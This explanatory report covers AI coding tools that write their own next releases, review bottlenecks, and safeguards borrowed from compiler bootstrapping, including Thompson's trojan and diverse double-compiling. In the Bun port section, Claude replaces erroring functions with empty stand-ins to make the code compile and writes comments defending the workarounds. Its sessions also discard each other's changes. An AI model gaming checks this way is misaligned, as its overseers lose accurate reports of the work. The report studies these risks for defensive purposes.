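# AI coding tools that build their own next release: risks and tests

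## What it means for a tool to build its own next release

An AI coding tool is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests", and then reads, writes, runs and tests software until the job is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two prominent examples. Engineers at both companies use these tools to develop the tools themselves, and the tools now write most of the code. An OpenAI spokesperson told the trade site LeadDev that Codex had generated more than 90% of the code in its own app.

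A tool is self-hosting when its makers use it to produce its next version. (The term more often means running software on one's own servers, but this report doesn't use it that way.) Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, have compiled themselves for decades. Unlike a compiler, which translates code that someone else wrote, a coding tool also writes code.

### The model and the harness

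A coding tool has two parts. The model is the trained neural network that produces text and code. The harness is the program around the model: its prompts, tools, permissions and memory handling, and the loop that runs them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such tools and describes an agent (a system that acts over many steps) as a model plus a harness. Anthropic's *Glossary* makes the same distinction, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

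On its own, a model only returns text. The harness sends it the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, for instance to run the test suite. The harness checks whether the user's permissions allow this, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six steps in a typical repair: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

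Harnesses vary widely in size. The smallest that Barbaste and colleagues studied has about 100 lines of code and one tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools.

Changes to a coding tool's harness can make the tool worse even when the model stays the same. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed, changed only the harness, and ran 35 successive releases of one tool, Qwen Code, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly from first release to last, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text that users pay for) and tool calls. Every concrete case of decline that they documented had passed the project's automated checks. They also found that five open-source tools averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so a self-hosting tool can go through many generations in a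 month.

### What a release contains

A release is everything a company publishes under one version number for users to run. It includes prompts and default settings, which can do as much damage as source code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes. One was a coding bug. Another lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, which Anthropic reversed a month later. The third added an instruction to keep messages short to the system prompt, the standing text that the harness sends to the model with every request. One evaluation later showed that this instruction reduced performance by 3%. The company's model-serving layer was unaffected.

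A release also includes code from elsewhere. Claude Code runs on Bun, a runtime that executes JavaScript and TypeScript code, and ships with Bun packed into the same file. When Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025, Bun said, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." Users install a compiled file for their type of computer. Anthropic publishes a signed list of checksums with each release so that users can confirm they have the file the company built.

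The current version is the one in use now, and engineers compare new versions against it. A candidate is a finished new version that is frozen for testing and not yet in general use.

### One change, followed through the loop

Suppose the current version, version n, has a small defect. When a test produces a long log, the harness passes only the first 200 lines to the model, although the error is usually at the end.

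1. An engineer opens version n in the folder that holds the tool's own source code and asks for a fix.
2. Version n finds the function that shortens logs and rewrites it to keep the last 200 lines.
3. Version n writes a test for the new behaviour and runs it along with the older tests.
4. A second session of version n, which has not seen the first session's reasoning, reviews the change. A person may read it too.
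5. The engineer, or the tool itself, merges the change into the main copy of the source.
6. A build server compiles the source, packs it with the prompts, default settings, dependencies and runtime, and signs the result. This file is the candidate.
7. The company sends the candidate to some users as version n+1, and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Claude Code normally downloads updates in the background and switches over at the next start.
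8. The engineers are users as well. They open version n+1 and ask it for the next change.

Ordinary software lacks the last step, so a bug in a spreadsheet program does not usually make its programmers worse at programming. When a coding tool correctly fixes its function for shortening logs, version n+1 gets error messages from its own tests that version n never received. But if the fix cuts off the line that names the failing test, version n+1 has worse information for all its later work, including repairing that function.

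In 2026, Claude Code rewrote Bun, the runtime it ships on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude Code translate about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust over 11 days in May, with up to 64 Claude sessions working at once. One session wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changed lines, were told to find faults in them. The new code then had to pass Bun's entire existing test suite, which has more than a million assertions. Sumner checked that the tests were really running and merged the result himself. On June 17, Claude Code 2.1.181 shipped on the new runtime, which earlier versions of Claude Code had written. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation. He searched the Claude Code file on his own machine and found the label of a Bun version newer than any full release on Bun's public page.

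Even with these precautions, the rewrite caused 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before now worked worse or failed. Bun's team has fixed them all. One could not appear in a debug build, the version developers run while working. A line of Rust that looked just like the Zig original was inside a check that the compiler removes from release builds, so the release build skipped the useful work that line did. Testing the source or a developer's build therefore cannot replace testing the file that users will install.

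### Author, judge and releaser

A tool in this loop can hold up to three roles. As author, it writes the code. As judge, it helps decide whether the code is good enough by writing or running tests, or by reviewing the change. As releaser, it can merge a change and send a build to users.

In the Bun rewrite, Claude wrote the code and did much of the judging, but the decisive tests predated that code and a person had the power to merge. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that went much further. Over five months, Codex wrote about a million lines of a new product, along with its tests, release tooling and review comments. Human review is optional, and the agents often merge their own work.

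When one system does several of these jobs, such as writing and reviewing changes, the reviewer can share the author's misunderstandings and overlook the faults they cause. As an invented example, suppose 2% of changes contain a serious fault and the reviewer overlooks one fault in ten. If the reviewer's oversights are independent of the author's, one change in 500 passes review with a serious fault. Now suppose 30% of the faults come from a misunderstanding that author and reviewer share. The reviewer overlooks all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 37% altogether, so about one change in 135 passes with a serious fault. In general, if a share *s* of the faults comes from shared misunderstandings and the reviewer misses a fraction *m* of the others, the overall miss rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*, which cannot fall below *s* however careful the reviewer becomes.

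Nobody outside the companies knows how large *s* is for real tools. Hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewer, as Sumner did, should lower *s*, but two sessions of one model still share whatever that model gets wrong. According to Anthropic's account of the spring complaints, the company re-ran its automated reviewer on the faulty changes, with the surrounding code available. The reviewer found the coding bug when it ran on the newer Opus 4.7 but missed it on Opus 4.6. This evidence is limited to a single bug, which human reviewers had also missed.

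The power to release adds a different kind of risk, because it removes the last point at which someone else can reject a release. It may also let the tool change the acceptance gate, the rule or program that decides whether a candidate may replace the current version. The gate is usually ordinary code in a repository, so a tool that can merge changes there might loosen it by accident, for example while cleaning up a test that fails intermittently.

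Lopopolo defends his team's light checks by arguing that corrections take little effort and waiting holds up work. He may well be right about that product, which is an internal beta separate from Codex. If it breaks, Codex still works and the team can use it to make the fix. The argument is much weaker for a self-hosting tool, because a bad release can make the next correction harder.

### What the loop is not

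Rebuilding the harness does not produce a new model. Versions n and n+1 may well call the same model, and harnesses change far more often than companies retrain models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet."

Harness changes and model changes are not perfectly separate. OpenAI has reported that the Codex team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's own training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps to tell the two kinds of change apart. A coding agent keeps submitting patches it has not tested. One remedy adds an instruction to its prompt to run the tests first, and leaves the model as it was. Another changes the rule that picks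 examples for future training, so that later models learn from more corrected cases of this mistake. Only the first is a harness change, and a company can undo it by deleting the instruction. Once a model has been trained on a bad example, the company has to return to an older model or train again.

Claude Code and Codex also differ from research agents that rewrite themselves unattended and keep whatever raises a benchmark score. As Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOSS*, those agents are small programs, whereas a product has a large codebase, live users and saved user data to protect. The system presented in *MOSS* falls somewhere between the two. It rewrites an assistant program's code without help, then waits for the user's consent before installing the result. People normally approve changes to a commercial product, though their review can become cursory. Lopopolo mentions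 routine clean-up changes that mostly take under a minute to review and then merge automatically.

### Three kinds of failure

The most dramatic failure is a fault that damages the tool's ability to repair itself. Suppose version 48 of a tool has an edit command that drops the last line of any file longer than 2,000 lines, and the command's own source file is 2,400 lines long. Each time version 48 tries to fix the command, it damages the file that holds the fix, so the engineers must go back to version 47 or make the repair by hand. Cai and colleagues faced a simpler form of this problem, because a program that has shut down cannot start its own replacement. They gave that task to a separate process that keeps running.

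A fault or bad habit can leave the tool working and still pass from one version to the versions it helps to build. This report calls that contamination. Suppose version 48 tends to ignore network errors and continue with an empty result, and it writes this pattern into a dozen places in its own source. Version 49 takes those files as a guide to the house style and repeats the pattern in a new update checker, which then reports "no update available" whenever the network is down. Lopopolo reports an everyday example, in which Codex repeats patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones, and his team at first spent every Friday cleaning up. The engineers later wrote their preferences down as fixed rules and had Codex search for violations, but this catches only the habits that somebody has already noticed.

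A test can also repeat its author's mistake. Suppose a specification gives the time limit for a stuck command as 30,000 milliseconds, and version 48 misreads the figure as seconds when writing both the code that stops the command and the test of that code. The test passes, as would a hundred more based on the same misreading, and version 49 lets a stuck command run for more than eight hours.

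## How far Claude Code and Codex already build themselves

Claude Code and Codex write most of their own new code, but people still choose the work and usually decide what to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have given several percentages for this, but the figures are hard to compare because some cover one product, some cover a whole company, and one covers a single engineer.

### The published figures

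Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave an early figure in May 2025 for the share of the tool's code written by AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given several for the whole company. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, collects and disputes them.

| Date | Speaker | Share written by AI | Code counted |
|---|---|---|---|
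| May 2025 | Boris Cherny | "near 80" percent | Claude Code's own code |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Dario Amodei | 90% | Code "on many teams" at Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Ryan Lopopolo, OpenAI | 100% | One new internal product |
| March 2026 | Boris Cherny | 100% | His own code |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | more than 80% | Lines merged into production code |

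OpenAI has also said that Codex builds the vast majority of Codex, a claim too vague to check. The figure of more than 90% that an OpenAI spokesperson gave LeadDev covers the Codex app.

The dispute goes back to March 2025, when Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly, though journalists mostly repeated his first answer.

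Redwood Research argued that the forecast had failed. It estimated that a minority of Anthropic's teams had reached 90%, and that the company-wide average was about 50% of lines merged into the shared code that colleagues use or the company ships. Including throwaway scripts would bring the average closer to 90%, but few people would understand "90% of code" that way. The 50% estimate draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it any better than they can check Amodei's figure. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish a number in a more formal document and explain exactly how it had counted.

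Anthropic did roughly that in mid-2026, though without mentioning Redwood. A footnote to *When AI builds itself* explains that the 90% Anthropic's leaders quote includes scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80% covers only lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Redwood had drawn much the same distinction. Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative, because the tracing has gaps and because the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generates automatically. If 80 lines in 100 came from Claude, 10 from such software and 10 from people, Claude's share excluding the automatically generated files would be 80 out of 90, or 89%.

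Redwood's 50% and Anthropic's 80% can both be right, because they are seven months apart and the share was rising quickly. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. On the stricter count, Amodei's prediction was several months too early. Neither figure is for Claude Code alone, and Cherny's 100% is for one engineer's work.

### What "written by" leaves out

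These percentages measure how much of the code's text AI wrote. In the earlier example of a tool that cuts long logs in the wrong place, an engineer might spend a morning finding the cause, decide that the tool should keep the last 200 lines, and type a two-sentence request. Claude Code writes 40 lines. The engineer reads them, rejects one test, asks for a better one and merges the result. Claude gets credit for 100% of the change, and the statistics omit the engineer's choice of problem, design, review and decision to merge.

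The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of little value. The time engineers spend on other work also limits the gain. If writing code takes half of an engineer's day and a tool instantly does 90% of the writing, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 of a day, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even a tool that wrote all the code instantly would only double the engineer's speed, because the other half of the day's work would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

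Anthropic's staff think they gain more than that. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measures more directly how far a tool can build itself by counting the pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that an AI agent handles alone. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article on DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but engineers fully delegated only 11.9% of pull requests to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so still needed a person to steer or contribute, and a person checks every change before release.

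The 75% and the 88% are compatible because one is a share of lines and the other is a share of changes. If AI drafts ten changes of 100 lines each and an engineer rewrites 20 lines in nine of them, AI has written 82% of the final lines but finished only one change in ten by itself. For a self-hosting tool, the share of changes is probably more useful, since it roughly indicates how often a person worked closely enough on the code to notice a fault.

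Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in a heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to iXBT, this assessment was based on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists. Six weeks later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists build the next model, a much looser meaning than Anthropic's, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to.

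OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, made a similar estimate for research work: without help, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely with the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models for users. An agent may well write nearly every line of that code and still need human help on three out of four tasks.

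### What engineers do when they write no code

The OpenAI team that had Codex write an entire product banned hand-written code. Lopopolo says the ban forced the engineers to build whatever Codex needed to work quickly. Three engineers started from an empty repository in late August 2025, and the team later grew to seven. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though no second team did it by hand for comparison.

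An engineer describes a task and starts Codex. Codex writes the change, reviews it, and has other agents review it too. It responds to their comments and any from people, and repeats this until all the agent reviewers approve the change. A single run can last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

The team soon ran short of people to test the product, so it set up Codex to start a separate copy of the app for each change, operate it through a browser's developer tools, and read its logs and performance measurements. An engineer could then ask Codex to make the app start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure the result itself. When Codex fixes a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the app working after the fix.

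The engineers still decide which work comes first, turn users' feedback into criteria that a change must meet, and check the results. When Codex fails at something, they ask what tool, rule or document it lacked and have Codex add it, rather than writing the missing code themselves. At first they put all their guidance into one large file, but it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents.

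They also set strict rules for the program's structure, under which each part may depend only on certain others. Automatic checks enforce these rules, and their error messages include instructions for Codex on how to fix violations. Codex also wrote the code for these checks, which test its own work against the rules people chose.

Lopopolo warns that other projects shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment in structure and tools. His team doesn't yet know whether a program built this way will keep a coherent design over several years. The team also had the advantage of starting from scratch, while most self-hosting work means changing a large program that people already depend on.

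### How Claude ported Bun

Bun's team kept finding crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in handling memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes before the program can run. Sumner estimates that porting Bun to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no other improvements to Bun in that time. Porting it with Claude cost around $165,000 at the list price for model use.

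Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Claude then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Zig leaves to the programmer but Rust requires the code to state. After a trial on three files, Sumner started porting all 1,448.

Within about two minutes, several Claude sessions sharing one working copy of the code began running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, including one another's. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid those commands, and the work resumed.

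A later problem is more relevant to self-hosting. When the goal was to get the code to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. The compiler couldn't detect the empty functions, but Sumner caught the problem because he was reading the output. He told the reviewing sessions to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and this stopped within a few hours.

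Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so it worked unchanged on the Rust version and didn't depend on anything Claude had written during the port. On Debian Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. By May 14 the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and nobody had deleted or skipped a test to make it pass.

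The port added just over a million lines in 11 days, more than anyone could have read in that time. At 400 lines an hour, a fairly brisk pace for careful review, one person would need about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Sumner compared many passages with the Zig original himself. For the rest, he checked that the reviewing sessions were catching real differences and making the code follow the guide.

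Most of the 19 regressions came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently, like the vanishing check described earlier. In another case, text with an odd number of bytes crashed the new version, while the old version had ignored the extra byte.

One regression had a more ordinary cause, a temporary value that was never replaced. Bun stores long file names in blocks of memory, and the port set the block size to 64, with a comment saying that the real value would come in a later phase. The Zig version had used 2,048. The number of names that Bun could hold fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit and crashed. The problem got past the reviewing sessions even though the comment described it, and the tests presumably never used enough files to expose it.

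Sumner merged the port on May 14 but did not yet trust it enough to release it. Claude Code moved to it on June 17. Typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and, in Sumner's words, "barely anyone noticed". As of July 8, Bun itself still offered the Rust version only as a preview.

By then the team had also completed 11 rounds of automated security review and set up continuous testing with random inputs. When that testing finds a bug, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes. He works for Anthropic and used one of its unreleased models for much of the port, so his account isn't neutral, but he describes the failures in detail. The port is good evidence that Claude can rebuild a major part of its own tool when a large, independent test suite already exists, though few parts of a coding tool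 are likely to have one as thorough.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

A typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the count is a better measure of how much code there is to read. An engineer who spent one hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read everything at the same pace.

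Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can be merged, but this helps only as far as Claude can judge its own code. *When AI builds itself* gives no figure for how much merged code people still read.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used language models to estimate how long the merged pull requests in OpenAI's Codex repository would have taken an experienced developer without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours of work. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently. Across OpenAI, code shipped per active contributor has risen several-fold from its level before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its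 Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

A rough calculation shows why Lopopolo's team made human review optional. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. At 3.5 pull requests a day, each engineer would have to read about 2,300 lines. At 400 lines an hour, that would take nearly six hours and leave little time for deciding what to build. The true load may be higher, because the million lines exclude code that Codex wrote and later replaced during the five months.

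Research outside the AI companies also finds that code review is slowing development. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton on developers who adopted AI. Lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in finished software. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers also left 35% more comments on each one, and the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. The delay is partly good news, since it suggests that people at these companies were still reading the code and finding things to correct. But a company that releases several versions a week can't wait ten days for each change, so it will be more tempted to cut reviews short.

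In open-source projects, usually only one person checks an agent's work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests that Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot produced between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer both reviewed the agent's code and made any corrections. The share rises to nearly nine in ten when it includes cases where one person reviewed the code and changed nothing. Even small teams with more than 30 such pull requests mostly kept to one reviewer.

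That reviewer is often the person who wrote the request, and may repeat a misunderstanding when checking the result. Raida and Hou found that projects merged about the same share of pull requests with one reviewer (81.2%) as with several people involved (80.3%). They did not track later bug fixes or reversals, so their data can't show whether lone reviewers let more faults through.

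## What self-compiling compilers teach

When a tool writes more code than people can read, its makers need other ways to check the next version it builds. Compiler writers have had a similar problem since at least 1962, when Timothy Hart and Mike Levin at MIT made a Lisp compiler that could compile itself. Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions a compiler produces, even when those instructions make up its next version.

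### How a compiler comes to compile itself

A compiler produces a binary, which is a file of machine instructions. The compiler is a program too, so something has to compile it first. A new language has no compiler yet, so its designers must write the first one in another language. Rust's first compiler was written in OCaml, according to Rust's *What Bootstrapping does*. Once a language has a working compiler, its designers can write a new one in the language itself, compile that with the old one, and use each version to compile the next. Programmers call this process bootstrapping. The Rust project abandoned the OCaml compiler long ago, and the only way to build a current Rust compiler is with a slightly older one.

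Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed an odd consequence of this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). C programmers write a new line as `\n`, and Thompson's example adds `\v` for the vertical tab, a character with the code number 11. The existing compiler doesn't support `\v` yet, so it rejects source code that defines `\v` as `\v`. The programmer therefore writes 11 instead, compiles the source, installs the result, and then replaces the 11 with `\v`. The new compiler accepts this. The number 11 no longer appears in that code, yet every later compiler still translates `\v` to 11, because each binary passes the value on to the next.

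What a self-compiled compiler does therefore depends on its source and also on the binary that compiled it.

### The three-stage build

GCC, the standard compiler on most Linux systems, has a routine check for mistakes in this process. As GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes, the normal build compiles the same source three times:

1. The compiler already on the machine compiles the new source and produces stage 1.
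2. Stage 1 compiles the same source and produces stage 2.
3. Stage 2 compiles the same source and produces stage 3.

Stages 2 and 3 should then match byte for byte. Stage 1 usually looks different because the old compiler generated its machine code, while stage 1 generated the code for stage 2. But stages 1 and 2 come from the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. When they compile GCC's source, stage 1 produces stage 2, and stage 2 produces stage 3. If those outputs differ, stages 1 and 2 behave differently and something has gone wrong.

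According to the GCC installation guide, a mismatch normally means that the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is potentially a serious bug. The default comparison leaves out debugging information. On a few systems the files always differ, so the check is useless.

A match between a compiler and its self-compiled copy proves much less than a mismatch. David A. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), points out that the build tests only the language features that the compiler's own source uses. A fault that reproduces itself also gives a match. Wheeler found one in tcc, a small C compiler that mishandled a certain conversion of 8-bit numbers. Because tcc's own source relied on that conversion, compiling tcc with itself produced a binary with some unnecessarily long instructions. The binary could still reproduce itself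 exactly, and Wheeler noticed the fault only when he used a different compiler.

The nearest equivalent for a coding tool is to have a candidate release change its own source code. This test will probably reveal a broken edit command. But a tool written in TypeScript can pass without editing any Java, and a bad coding pattern in the tool's output will look normal if its source already contains the same pattern.

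### Building with a pinned earlier version

Rust's build starts by downloading a specific earlier compiler, by default a recent beta. For instance, version 1.86.0-beta.1 compiled the development source of 1.87. The downloaded compiler produces stage 1, which compiles the source again to produce stage 2, the compiler that users receive. Building a stage 3 compiler for comparison is optional.

According to an older copy of the file in which Rust records its starting compiler, development versions start from the beta, the beta starts from the current stable release, and each stable release starts from the previous one. Fixing the starting version is called pinning. If Monday's development compiler is broken, it can't damage Tuesday's, because Tuesday's build starts from the pinned version again. However, the compiler's own source can't use some new features until they reach the beta.

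Self-hosting coding tools could follow the same rule. In the loop described earlier, engineers open version n+1 and immediately ask it for the next change. With pinning, they would keep using version n to work on the tool until version n+1 had proved reliable elsewhere. They would find some of version n+1's bugs later, since they would use it less, but those bugs would have fewer chances to get into version n+2. Pinning can't help with a fault already in the pinned version.

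### Thompson's attack

Thompson's lecture is famous for turning the `\v` trick into an attack. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the possibility in 1974, in a security study of the Multics operating system, and Thompson carried it out on the Unix C compiler:

1. He added code to the compiler's source that recognised the Unix login program. When the compiler compiled that program, it inserted a back door, so that login accepted a password of Thompson's choice as well as the user's own.
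2. He added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler's own source. When the compiler compiled itself, this code inserted both pieces into the result. To do so it had to contain a copy of itself, a known programming trick.
3. He compiled the altered source with the normal compiler and installed the result as the official one.
4. He deleted both pieces from the source, which was now clean.

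When someone recompiles the clean source with the official compiler, the compiler detects that it is compiling its own source and puts both pieces of the trojan (harmful code hidden in a useful program) back into the new binary. That binary does the same next time. Recompiling therefore doesn't remove the trojan, and reading the source doesn't reveal it, because it is in the compiler's binary.

A three-stage build that starts from this compiler produces three compilers with the trojan, and stages 2 and 3 match. But Thompson's first attempt would have failed this comparison. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Another group at Bell Labs, where Thompson worked, noticed the extra byte and experimented until the trojan stopped reproducing, perhaps without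 ever learning what it was. The code now available to the public doesn't have this bug.

Attackers have also tampered with compilers outside the laboratory. In 2009 the Win32.Induc virus altered copies of the Delphi compiler so that every program they compiled carried the virus. In 2015 a counterfeit copy of Apple's Xcode development tools put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) applies Thompson's idea to self-modifying coding agents, where the attack enters through poisoned benchmarks.

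### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer suggested a defence in a short online posting in 1998. Wheeler worked out the details, named it diverse double-compiling and tested it. It checks whether a compiler binary came from the source code its makers published.

The test checks a suspect compiler, A, that was supposedly built by a parent compiler, P. It also needs the source of both and an unrelated compiler, T. The notation c(*source*, *compiler*) means the binary that the compiler produces from that source.

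1. Rebuild A exactly as its makers say they built it, and check that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, the build records are probably incomplete, and the rest of the test can't succeed.
2. Compile the parent's source with the unrelated compiler: X = c(*source of P*, T).
3. Compile A's source with the result: Y = c(*source of A*, X).
4. Compare Y with A, byte for byte.

X's instructions will differ from P's because T generated them. But X does what P's source says, so it should compile A's source exactly as an untampered P would. If P contains Thompson's trojan, it has put the trojan into A. T doesn't insert the trojan, so X and Y don't have it, and the comparison fails. When A and P share the same source, as they often do, the tester compiles that source twice.

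Wheeler has repeatedly had to explain that his test doesn't require two different compilers to produce the same binary. Two C compilers will translate a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. In his test, the program being compiled is itself a compiler, and its output, which corresponds to the 4, is another compiler.

Wheeler gave a computer-checked proof that if Y and A are identical, A corresponds to its source. The proof assumes that T can compile P's source and gives it the intended meaning. P must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input, but T need not be. The testers need genuine copies of the files and a computer that doesn't interfere with the test. T and its environment must contain no trojan that affects the test, though T can be slow or even contain trojans that affect other programs.

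He then tried the method on four compilers. For tcc he used GCC as the unrelated compiler, and at first the binaries didn't match. One cause was the 8-bit bug, and the other was two unused bytes that tcc never set to a fixed value. After he worked around both, the files were identical. He also tested a pair of small Lisp compilers, one of which contained a trojan. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source, so a bootstrap test couldn't tell them apart. The output of diverse double-compiling matched the compiler without the trojan but differed from the other, and the differing code plainly referred to a login program.

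In the largest test, Wheeler checked GCC 3.0.4 with Intel's icc compiler. This test also failed at first. Wheeler found that GCC's build, contrary to its manual, copied a support library from one stage to the next without recompiling it, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. After he corrected the build, the results matched. He had to make his own GCC binary for this test because the Fedora Linux project hadn't kept enough information to recreate the one it distributed.

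A successful comparison shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. If the source contains a back door, the test will still pass, so someone has to read the source too. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker puts a trojan in the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the trojan may remain in version 3's binary, and reviewers who read only the source of versions 1 and 3 will miss it. He recommends running the test on every release before anyone uses it to compile another.

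The other way to beat the test is to put the same trojan in T. That is difficult because the defender can choose T after the attack, or write a new compiler and keep it secret. An older version of A makes a much weaker T, since both versions may have inherited the trojan from a common ancestor. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, got identical results on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomed this as the first public use of the method by anyone else, but thought it added only limited confidence because the systems had so much in common.

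### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to shrink the first binary until a person can read it. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how Guix, a Linux distribution, came to build more than 22,000 packages from a starting program of 357 bytes. That program, hex0, turns pairs of digits into bytes. Its source lists every byte of the binary as two digits, with comments. Anyone can check the binary against this list, so Guix counts the binary as source code. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and after many steps the chain reaches a simple C compiler and eventually GCC.

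As of 2023, the process still relied on a 25 MiB program, about 73,000 times the size of hex0, to run the first builds, but it had removed most of the unreadable binaries it once needed. Coding tools have no comparable process, because the model is a huge set of numbers that nobody can read, and no small, readable program can replace it.

### A coding agent that wrote itself again

In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reports a bootstrap with a coding agent in place of the compiler. Monperrus first had a language model write a 926-word specification for a small agent. The specification covers the agent's command-line options, its connection to a model, how it handles conversations, tools and errors, and the loop that runs them.

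Monperrus gave this specification to Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, and asked it to "implement the spec in a single python file". Claude Code produced a working agent that needed no corrections. He then gave the new agent the same specification and the same request, and it wrote a second agent. He checked both agents by hand and found that they met the specification.

He writes *s* for the specification and F for the step from a specification and an agent to a program:

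agent0 = F(*s*, Claude Code)

agent1 = F(*s*, agent0)

Claude Code corresponds to the old compiler that builds stage 1. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a blog post about the experiment, Monperrus suggests calling two agents equivalent if they pass the same tests against the specification. He argues that, by this definition, the series agent0, agent1, agent2 and so on converges immediately.

This is much weaker than a match between stages 2 and 3 of GCC. Monperrus made only two generations, and his definition counts two programs as equal if both pass the tests, even if they behave differently outside them. For example, if the specification doesn't mention temporary files, one agent can delete them while the other leaves them to fill the disk.

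The notation also leaves out the model. Agent0 is only a harness, and a model did most of the work of writing agent1. *Dalek* (2026), a design for an agent that can rewrite its own parts, has the same division, with new ideas coming from a remote model or a person outside the program. Monperrus's second step shows that agent0's loop works well enough for a capable model to write one file. As with GCC's build, a fault in a part the task didn't use, perhaps the handling of a rare error, would go unnoticed.

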